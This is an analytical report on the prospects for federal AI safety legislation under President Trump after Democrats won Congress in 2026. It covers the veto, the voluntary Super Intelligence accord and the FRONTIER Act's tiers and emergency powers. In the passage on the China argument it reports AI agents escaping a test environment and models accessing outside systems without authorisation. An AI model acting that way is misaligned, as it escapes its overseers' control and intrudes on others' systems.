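# Democratic AI legislation under President Trump in 2027 and how a bill could pass, be vetoed or be resisted

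## The 2026 election result and the president's remaining powers

On 3 November 2026 the Democratic Party won majorities in both the House of Representatives and the Senate. Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. This is divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other controls one or both chambers of Congress. The division matters for artificial intelligence because the country has no general federal law on the safety of AI systems, many Democrats want one, and Trump has resisted the idea. In September 2026 Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" and later that month signed an accord with AI executives that rests on voluntary measures (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An AI bill can still become law in 2027 or 2028 if Trump consents or enough Republicans vote with Democrats to override his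 veto. It will then need agencies willing to enforce it.

### The seats

Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats and Republicans 173. The Associated Press (2026) reported the Democratic total on 3 December in *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* and described the majority as the party's largest since 1990. The other two seats, Louisiana's 5th and 6th districts, go to runoffs on 12 December because no candidate in either won a majority in November, according to Skinner (2026) in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*. The final Democratic total will therefore be 260, 261 or 262, and the difference does not affect the analysis of an AI bill.

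The final Senate count is 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans. The last race was in Alaska, where the Democrat Mary Peltola beat Senator Dan Sullivan. Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, notes that the 56 includes two independents who caucus with the Democrats, Angus King of Maine and Bernie Sanders of Vermont. Their seats are counted as Democratic here because they help the party form a majority.

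| Chamber | After the 2024 election (Democrats–Republicans) | After the 2026 election (Democrats–Republicans) | Needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 215–220 | 260–173, two seats open | 218 |
| Senate | 47–53 | 56–44 | 51 |

Lower figures still circulate. For example, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, gave 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with ten House seats and one Senate seat unassigned.

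Democratic leaders cannot assume that their 56-seat Senate majority will give them 56 votes for whatever AI bill they prefer. Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans, eight of them in states that Trump carried in 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Mary Peltola beats Dan Sullivan as Democrats clinch 56-44 Senate majority* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, looked at winners from Kansas to Maine to Texas and saw no single Democratic mandate on AI, which seems right. New senators from conservative states may still support AI rules, and some of their voters plainly worry about data centres and chatbots.

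### What the majorities gain

The new Congress, the 120th, meets on 3 January 2027. House Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries of New York for speaker (Williams 2026, *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries for House speaker, setting stage for historic first*), and the full House votes when it convenes. Katherine Clark of Massachusetts will be House majority leader. Chuck Schumer of New York, who has led the Senate Democrats since 2017, will be Senate majority leader.

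These leaders gain control of the agenda, which supporters of AI bills most obviously lacked in 2026. In September some House Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House instead went home early and did not plan to return until after the election. From January, Democrats will set the House calendar.

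AI's priority on that calendar is less certain. WilmerHale expects it to top the agenda in January. In *Majority Leader-Elect Clark Releases 2027 House Calendar* (2026), Clark names lower costs, health care and holding "the crooks accountable", but does not mention AI. A press release about a calendar is weak evidence of priorities, but AI bills will have to compete for scarce floor time.

The majority also chairs the committees. A chair decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to produce documents or testify. Minority members can request the same things by letter, but recipients can ignore those requests.

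WilmerHale predicts that the new chairs will use hearings and subpoenas early, and on the administration as much as on companies. It expects them to question the Commerce Department about approvals of advanced AI chip sales to China, the Department of War (the Pentagon) about AI in military planning, and the government's cybersecurity agency about staff and budget cuts. It also expects questions about the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the federal AI testing office that began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. These would cover what evaluations CAISSI now carries out and how changes of leadership have affected its independence. AI developers can expect inquiries into how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and possibly into their donations to the White House ballroom project. WilmerHale sells advice on investigations,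 so it has some reason to forecast many of them. Still, hearings and subpoenas need no presidential signature, so Democrats can start this part of their programme at once.

The Senate also votes on the president's nominees to run agencies and sit as judges, and each needs a simple majority. If every senator votes, the 44 Republicans will need at least six Democrats, plus the vice president's tie-breaking vote, to confirm anyone. Democrats can therefore reject a nominee whose views on AI they dislike, or ask for commitments in return for their votes. Congress writes the annual spending bills, so the administration has to bargain with it over funding, including for any office that tests AI.

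### What the president keeps

Trump can still veto bills. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the Democrats are short of that in both.

Trump also keeps control of the federal agencies. He can dismiss the heads of the departments of Commerce, Justice and War at will, and they decide day to day how hard to enforce a law and how many people to assign to it. They can also act on AI companies under existing laws. During 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Franzen concludes that even an administration friendly to the industry could threaten one supplier's access to government business without a new AI statute.

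The president can also issue executive orders, which are written instructions to agencies that Congress does not vote on. Trump used one to tell the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Another, issued on 29 September 2026, told agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their documents. Franzen points out that this order changed terminology and did not establish that current systems surpass human intelligence. An order generally cannot place new duties on private companies unless an existing law gives the president that authority. That is one reason the White House also turned to voluntary commitments on 29 September. In the Super Intelligence accord, AI companies agreed to run their own safeguards, accept external audits and give their boards a supervisory role. The accord created no regulator, and its text leaves room for later legislation.

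The election does not undo any of this by itself. A future president can cancel an executive order, and Congress can pass a law that supersedes one, but Trump can veto that law.

Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concludes that Democrats cannot write AI rules on their own and that the vote's main effect is to stop Republicans from passing a single national standard that would override state AI laws. The first conclusion follows from the veto and the Senate's rules. The second is less certain, since Democrats might accept limits on state laws in exchange for federal safety duties. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

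### The route of a bill

An AI bill has to pass through six stages. Either chamber can usually go first; the order below starts with the House.

1. Committee. A member introduces the bill, and it goes to the committee or committees responsible for its subject. The chair decides whether to hold hearings and a markup. Most bills die here, simply because no one schedules a vote.

2. House vote. The leadership brings the bill to the floor, normally on terms that the House Rules Committee sets in advance, including which amendments members may offer. A simple majority passes it. A united House majority can move quickly at this point, and the minority can do little to stop it.

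3. Senate cloture and vote. Senators can delay or kill a bill by extending debate, a practice known as the filibuster. The vote that ends debate is called cloture, and it normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, which is more than the Democrats have. After cloture, a simple majority passes the bill.

4. Agreement on one text. The House and Senate must pass identical wording. One chamber can accept the other's version, or the two can trade amendments until they agree. They can also appoint a conference committee of members from both, which writes a compromise. Both chambers then vote on that compromise, and in the Senate opponents can filibuster again.

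5. The president's decision. Trump signs the bill or vetoes it, and after a veto Congress can attempt an override.

6. Enforcement. A law on AI will usually name an agency to carry it out. Officials there write detailed rules, typically after publishing a draft and taking public comments, then hire staff, investigate companies and seek penalties. Companies and states can challenge the rules in court. This can take years, and for the first two of them Trump's appointees would be in charge.

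A bill can pass Congress and be signed by the president but still change little if the agency responsible for it lacks the money to carry it out or is unwilling to do so.

### Frontier models, preemption and must-pass bills

Three terms come up in almost every argument about these bills.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. There is no agreed boundary, so each bill sets its own threshold for which models and developers it covers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, which only a few companies can afford. A lower threshold would cover more developers and probably draw more opposition.

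A federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same matter. In 2025 Republicans tried to include a moratorium on state AI regulation in a large budget bill, but ninety-nine senators voted against the moratorium (Jackson, 2025, *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*). It would have limited states' ability to regulate AI without putting federal safety rules in place of theirs. Jackson adds that the senators may have had 99 different reasons, so the vote doesn't show that all of them endorsed state regulation.

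A must-pass bill is one that Congress passes every year or cannot easily let lapse, such as defence authorisation or government funding. Lawmakers attach other measures to these bills because opponents then have to block the whole package to stop one part of it. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year. ABC News' *Congress returns for crowded lame-duck session* (2026) lists the act and a government funding deadline as unfinished business for the lame-duck session, the old Congress's final weeks after the election.

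### The outgoing Congress's record

The Republican Congress that ends in January passed one notable law touching AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It puts no safety duties on the developers of frontier models. The White House sent Congress a blueprint for federal AI legislation in March 2026, but no such framework had left committee by August, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that more lawmakers said they were willing to regulate AI development in September, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and others in the industry issued warnings. They still lacked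 consensus, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked to Trump's continued opposition. By the end of September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on the electricity costs of AI, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau and colleagues. The Senate can skip its usual steps when every senator agrees, so a single objection sends a bill back to the slower process. Democratic control of the calendar in 2027 will prevent Republican leaders from refusing to schedule a vote, but any senator will still be able to block fast-tracking.

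A bill that has not become law by the time the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires, even if one chamber has passed it. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bipartisan House bill on catastrophic AI risk by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Unless it becomes law in the remaining weeks, a member will have to reintroduce it under a new number, and it will start over in committee. Sponsors can draw on the support they have gathered and either reuse the text or rewrite it for a Congress with different leaders. Bills introduced in 2027 will stay alive until January 2029, so an AI bill that stalls in its first year can still move in its second.

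## Why the Trump administration opposes binding AI rules

The Trump administration gives two main reasons for opposing binding AI rules: they would slow American developers and let China overtake them, and differing state laws burden companies, especially small ones. The administration has still taken some steps to address AI risk. It has ordered security work on advanced models, and in September 2026 Trump signed a list of safety commitments with AI executives. It mainly opposes legal duties on the companies that build the models.

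### The position from January 2025 to September 2026

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

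The administration set out its programme that July in *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by claiming that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Franzen summarises the plan as promoting faster permits for infrastructure, fewer regulatory obstacles and exports of American AI technology. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, also lists recommendations that agencies consider a state's approach to AI when they award funding and that the government review past actions of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The plan also recommended model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity measures, so government testing of AI was part of the programme from the start.

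Trump launched the plan in a speech in Washington on 23 July 2025, saying that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". On 18 November 2025, he used his social media platform, Truth Social, to ask Congress for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones, warning, "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race." He posted again on 8 December that the United States was "beating ALL COUNTRIES" but that this would not last if 50 states were involved in rules and approvals.

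Three days later he signed the executive order on state AI laws. Its opening section, which gives most of the administration's reasoning, states that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the race. It then gives three objections to state laws: 50 regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; some laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models; and some states regulate beyond their own borders. The order directed federal officials to challenge state laws, but it also called for "a minimally burdensome national standard", so the administration was already asking for a federal law of some kind in 2025. Its March 2026 framework for such a law would displace state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

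The emphasis shifted slightly in June 2026. In another executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump repeated that America leads "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but he also acknowledged that advanced AI brings new national security considerations that agencies need to handle together. By August, officials were meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government regulates frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the secrecy.

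The terminology order of 29 September, which Trump signed on the same day as the Super Intelligence accord, has little legal effect. It initially kept the existing statutory definition of AI, as Franzen notes, so laws that use the term still apply to the same systems. The order fits the way Trump talks about the technology. At an event that morning, he vowed not to "stifle" something he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law, one of his few AI requests to Congress that Democrats could grant while giving up almost nothing.

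### The China argument

The administration rarely sets out the argument in full. It has four steps:

1. Leading the world in AI matters for American security and prosperity.
2. The American lead over China is narrow enough to lose.
3. Binding rules would slow American developers.
4. China would not slow down in return.

If all four hold, binding rules are a serious mistake. If rules do not slow developers much, the argument fails whatever China does.

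Few people in this debate deny that the lead matters. Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, also names "lasting leadership" as a goal. The case for a lead grew stronger in 2026, when AI systems proved able to break into computer networks, a capability a country would rather have before its rivals do. But staying ahead of China would not have prevented the incidents that three American companies have had with their own systems, and moving faster might produce more of them. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and gained access to a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta has also disclosed an incident.

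The size of America's lead is less clear. Trump has claimed both that America is beating every other country and that China could easily catch up. Both can be true if the lead is small, but he gave no measurement with either claim. Trahan also assumes that America is ahead.

If the lead is short, a law that held up every American release for months could use up much of it, while a law that made companies publish a safety plan would probably not delay a release at all. A short lead would also be awkward for the administration, since the federal government has placed no general safety duties on developers for almost two years. Light regulation may have preserved the lead, but by the administration's own account it has not made it secure.

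#### Whether rules slow developers

Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, calls the China argument "debunked". Her evidence is that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, yet the state is still home to many of the world's leading AI companies and America still has its lead.

This is useful evidence, though "debunked" is too strong. The companies' location shows little, because SB 53 applies to any developer that offers its models in California, so moving to Texas would not exempt them. The pace of new models is a better test, and American developers kept releasing stronger ones throughout 2026. But the law has been in force for less than a year, and no one can observe how fast they would have released models without it.

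SB 53 also imposes a light burden. It requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, but they don't need approval before releasing a model. Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would go much further by letting the government order corrective action or pause a model when a developer fails to deal with catastrophic risk. A pause would deliberately slow the developer. California's experience therefore supports transparency rules, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a federal power to stop a model.

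Good figures on what frontier AI rules cost are scarce, so the companies' own behaviour is probably the best available guide. Under the September accord, six of them agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors, and they later agreed to do both by the end of the year. They are unlikely to have accepted this if they expected it to make them lose the race. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The administration can fairly answer that a voluntary commitment is cheaper than a legal one, because a company can adjust or drop its own audit plan, while a statute brings lawyers, penalties and disputes over its wording.

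Investors seem to expect AI rules to cost the industry something. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the election, partly because of worries that the new Congress would slow AI development. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, also attributes the fall to doubts about whether the industry's huge spending will pay off, and it is hard to say how much each concern contributed. Even without slowing research, a liability rule could lower share prices by reducing expected profits.

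As a senator, Vance also warned that premature regulation could protect established companies from competition, because they can afford compliance staff and start-ups cannot. The concern is reasonable, and is one reason to be cautious when large developers ask for rules. A high revenue threshold like California's addresses much of it. The administration's own approach has a similar weakness, because the largest companies took part in the August talks and signed the accord, while smaller labs complained that they could not see the rules.

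#### Whether China would slow down

There is little evidence about how China would respond to binding US rules. Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out security assessments and register many public chatbots with the authorities before offering them. Chinese developers have managed to advance under these rules, much of which concern political content, but that does not show that Beijing would hold back its most capable models because Washington did.

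A unilateral American law also gives China little reason to slow down. A reciprocal slowdown would need an agreement and a way for each side to check that the other was complying. The two governments do talk at the highest level. Trump hosted a state dinner for China at the White House on 24 September 2026, and AI executives were among the guests. For now, it seems right to assume that China would not match an American slowdown. This is a strong argument against a bill that pauses training or release. It matters little for incident reports or audits, which may not slow American development.

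#### Chip sales to China

On 8 December 2025, Trump warned that state AI rules could end America's lead. The same day, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was not Nvidia's newest chip, but it was far better than what the company had been allowed to sell there before. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, and China has had trouble getting enough of them. Critics see a contradiction in warning that rules such as reporting requirements could endanger the US lead while allowing chip sales that seem to endanger it more.

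Trump answered that the deal did not cover Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips, so China would still be buying older hardware. Officials have also argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny revenue to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. On this view, the race is partly a contest for market share, which fits the Action Plan's emphasis on exports.

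The second answer depends on whether Chinese chipmakers could soon have met the demand themselves. If so, the sales do America little harm, but if not, they relieve a real shortage. The Action Plan is closer to the critics' view, since it describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security and recommends stricter enforcement of export controls. The chip policy makes it harder for the administration to cite America's lead as a reason to reject even modest rules, and Democrats will raise it whenever officials do so. The policy does not refute the China argument, though, because chip sales and binding rules could both harm the lead.

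### The argument about differing state laws

The administration's other argument is about the number of rules more than their strictness. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the December 2025 order as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". When Trump signed that order, the White House counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. Most state bills never become law, so the count overstates how many rules companies have to follow.

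The administration argues that state AI laws differ in their definitions, deadlines and penalties, and that a company offering one model nationwide has to track all of them. The company will usually build to the strictest law, because running a separate version for each state is impractical. One large state can then set policy for the whole country, including for people who can't vote for its legislators.

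This argument has some merit. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Trahan. A company covered by all three laws has to maintain different procedures and answer to different officials about the same model.

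But these laws do not contradict one another. A developer that reports within 72 hours has also met the 15-day deadline, and an audit done for Illinois does not break any California rule. New York brought its final text closer to California's before enacting it. The extra cost to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is probably small, and the start-ups that the December order mentions mostly fall below the thresholds. The burden is likely to be heavier under laws on the use of AI in hiring, lending or insurance, which can reach ordinary businesses in every state, so an argument against those laws does not necessarily apply to frontier safety laws.

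The best-known estimate of what a patchwork of state laws could cost is about privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, estimated that separate privacy laws in all 50 states could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. Privacy laws apply to almost any business that holds customer data. The estimate therefore suggests that a patchwork can be expensive when it covers the whole economy, but it cannot be applied to rules for a handful of AI developers.

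Opponents of preemption also distrust the administration's motive. Trahan points out that after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill, the White House tried to put it into a defence bill. The administration's answer is its March 2026 framework, which at least pairs preemption with a national policy. States also serve as a testing ground, and without California's law there would be no evidence of how American developers fare under frontier AI rules.

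Complaints about a patchwork of state laws support a single standard, which could be strict or lenient. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that wants uniform rules can therefore support a federal safety statute, and so could a president whose main complaint is the number of regulators. This makes the state-law argument easier to bargain over than the China argument.

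### What companies promised in the Super Intelligence accord

The accord, a very short document formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is the administration's alternative to legislation. Six executives signed it alongside Trump: Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. According to Franzen, Zuckerberg began the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the text.

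Each company agreed to four layers of controls. The September text set no deadlines, but on 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | First deadline |
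|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
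| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These are sensible measures, and several resemble what Democrats want to require. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step because it points towards a standard for self-regulation. However, he thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

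Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the obvious gap, enforcement, before the White House had released the text. No agency enforces the accord. The task force can convene the companies and publicise dates, but the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Companies choose their own auditors, and none of the four layers requires publication of an auditor's findings. The wording of the deadlines also varies, as the companies "committed" to minimum internal standards but will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

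Existing law may put a little pressure on companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so it could bring a case against a company that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit, but probably not against one that simply left the accord.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. "And it really is a form of protection," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Unlike a constitution, the voluntary accord is not backed by courts.

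However, the accord says that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The sentence is weak because it has no timetable and obliges no one to support a bill. But Trump signed the accord, and so did six companies that might otherwise lobby against such a bill. Any of them would find it hard to describe a bill limited to the four layers as unworkable.

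People close to the accord already interpret it differently. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu says Sacks treated the matter as settled. Amodei called it only "a start". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the country would stick with self-regulation, which fits what the administration has done since September.

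### Signs that the position could change

The task force is the most concrete sign. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027, just as the new committees in Congress are getting started. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk in three areas, one of which is "model control and accountability". Officials could use that report either to justify a narrow bill or to argue that the accord is enough.

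Trump has also considered going further than the accord. On 29 September he said he might set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, though he did not say who would sit on it. A board with real powers over companies would probably require legislation.

In November a series of outages affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, among others, and raised concern about cyberattacks and larger failures. Clayton said investigators had found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by a foreign state, and the administration maintains that the incidents were unconnected. Vance told Fox News, "We don't see a crisis coming down", but added that the government has to "be prepared for everything", which leaves open the use of emergency powers.

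Growing concern about AI agents that act outside human control has renewed calls for shutdown mechanisms, often called kill switches, which let people disable an AI system that behaves dangerously. Some Republicans in Congress want to require them. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas worked with a Democrat on a bill that would do so for the most powerful models, and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced a similar requirement in the Senate. Moran's bill would give authority to Clayton's office and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. A president who dislikes regulators may find it easier to accept a power that his own national security officials would hold. Shutdown rules also fit the China argument better than most proposals, since a company can build a shutdown mechanism without much delay to its models.

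Public opinion is another source of pressure. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. A later Reuters poll found that most voters wanted the government to write new rules. Trump cannot run again, but Republicans running in 2028 will face this pressure.

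Trump's ties to the industry give him a reason to oppose binding rules. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million between them. The money is unlikely to have led to his position, because he revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but it may make the position harder to abandon. Industry leaders disagree about regulation, though, and Trump could sign a modest safety bill with the support of several of them.

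So far the election has not changed what Trump says in public. Before the election, he promised to veto Democratic bills. On 6 November, three days after it, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but gave no details.

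## The AI bills Democrats plan to bring in 2027

Democrats have a handful of legislative texts from 2026, ranging from technical standards for AI agents to a criminal ban on the most capable AI systems, and some goals without a settled text. They have not agreed on a single AI bill for 2027. Members will have to reintroduce the texts in the new Congress and sign up sponsors again. The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed and seems the most likely basis for a law.

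Ranked by how much federal power over AI developers they would create, from most to least, the main proposals are:

| Proposal | Main federal power over developers | Republican sponsors in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced development, approve models before deployment | None |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's planned update | Order fixes or pause a model when a developer handles catastrophic risk badly | Not yet known |
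| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Suspend a model in an emergency, license outside evaluators | Obernolte, Houchin, Franklin |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | Moran |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Demand reports of incidents and dangerous capabilities | Moran |
| AI LEAD Act (liability) | Sue developers over defective AI products | Hawley |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Set purchasing standards for AI agents | Lawler |
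| Protection from data-centre electricity costs | None over models, though one version would halt construction | None for the moratorium |

The order of the bills is partly a judgement. For example, a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act could last longer than one under the FRONTIER Act, but the FRONTIER Act also covers models still in development and puts the largest companies under continuous assessment.

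### The FRONTIER Act

#### The June draft

The FRONTIER Act began as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI. Its frontier AI provisions would have required large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk and obtain a form of outside audit, and would have barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

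The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Technology companies praised this and consumer groups criticised it, according to Reuters' *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* (2026). Mollenkamp reported in CQ Roll Call that the idea of preemption had already brought Trahan significant pushback. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. The White House's scepticism of strict requirements was another obstacle, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

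#### The bill as introduced

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican sponsors, Obernolte, Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida, and three Democrats, Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee, and LegiScan records no later action. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Subramanyam had pushed for a markup in September and for new language on containing models.

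The sponsors dropped the parts on the workforce, cybersecurity, research and whistleblowers, and toughened some of what remained. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours and that the bill would create the first federal registry of frontier developers.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, the same threshold as in California's law. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

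| Tier | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
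| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed evaluator to assess the company continuously |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spends billions on a dangerous model but sells almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, which seems like a mistake in a bill about catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

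The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own risk framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. It reports to the Commerce Department and the company at least every six months, and the company has to publish a redacted copy of the report. The company chooses and pays its evaluator, but Commerce licenses evaluators and can revoke a licence, so an evaluator that goes easy on its client would risk losing its licence.

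A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The definition leaves out most of what voters complain about, including lost jobs, deepfakes and harm to children.

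Enforcement would start with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. The US Attorney General could sue to collect the fine, and so could any state attorney general who opts in to receive the companies' reports. Democrats who doubt that Trump's Justice Department would sue have good reason to protect the states' role.

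#### The emergency power

The introduced bill already lets the government stop a model. If the Commerce Secretary preliminarily determines that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending its development, release or internal use. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with new findings. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

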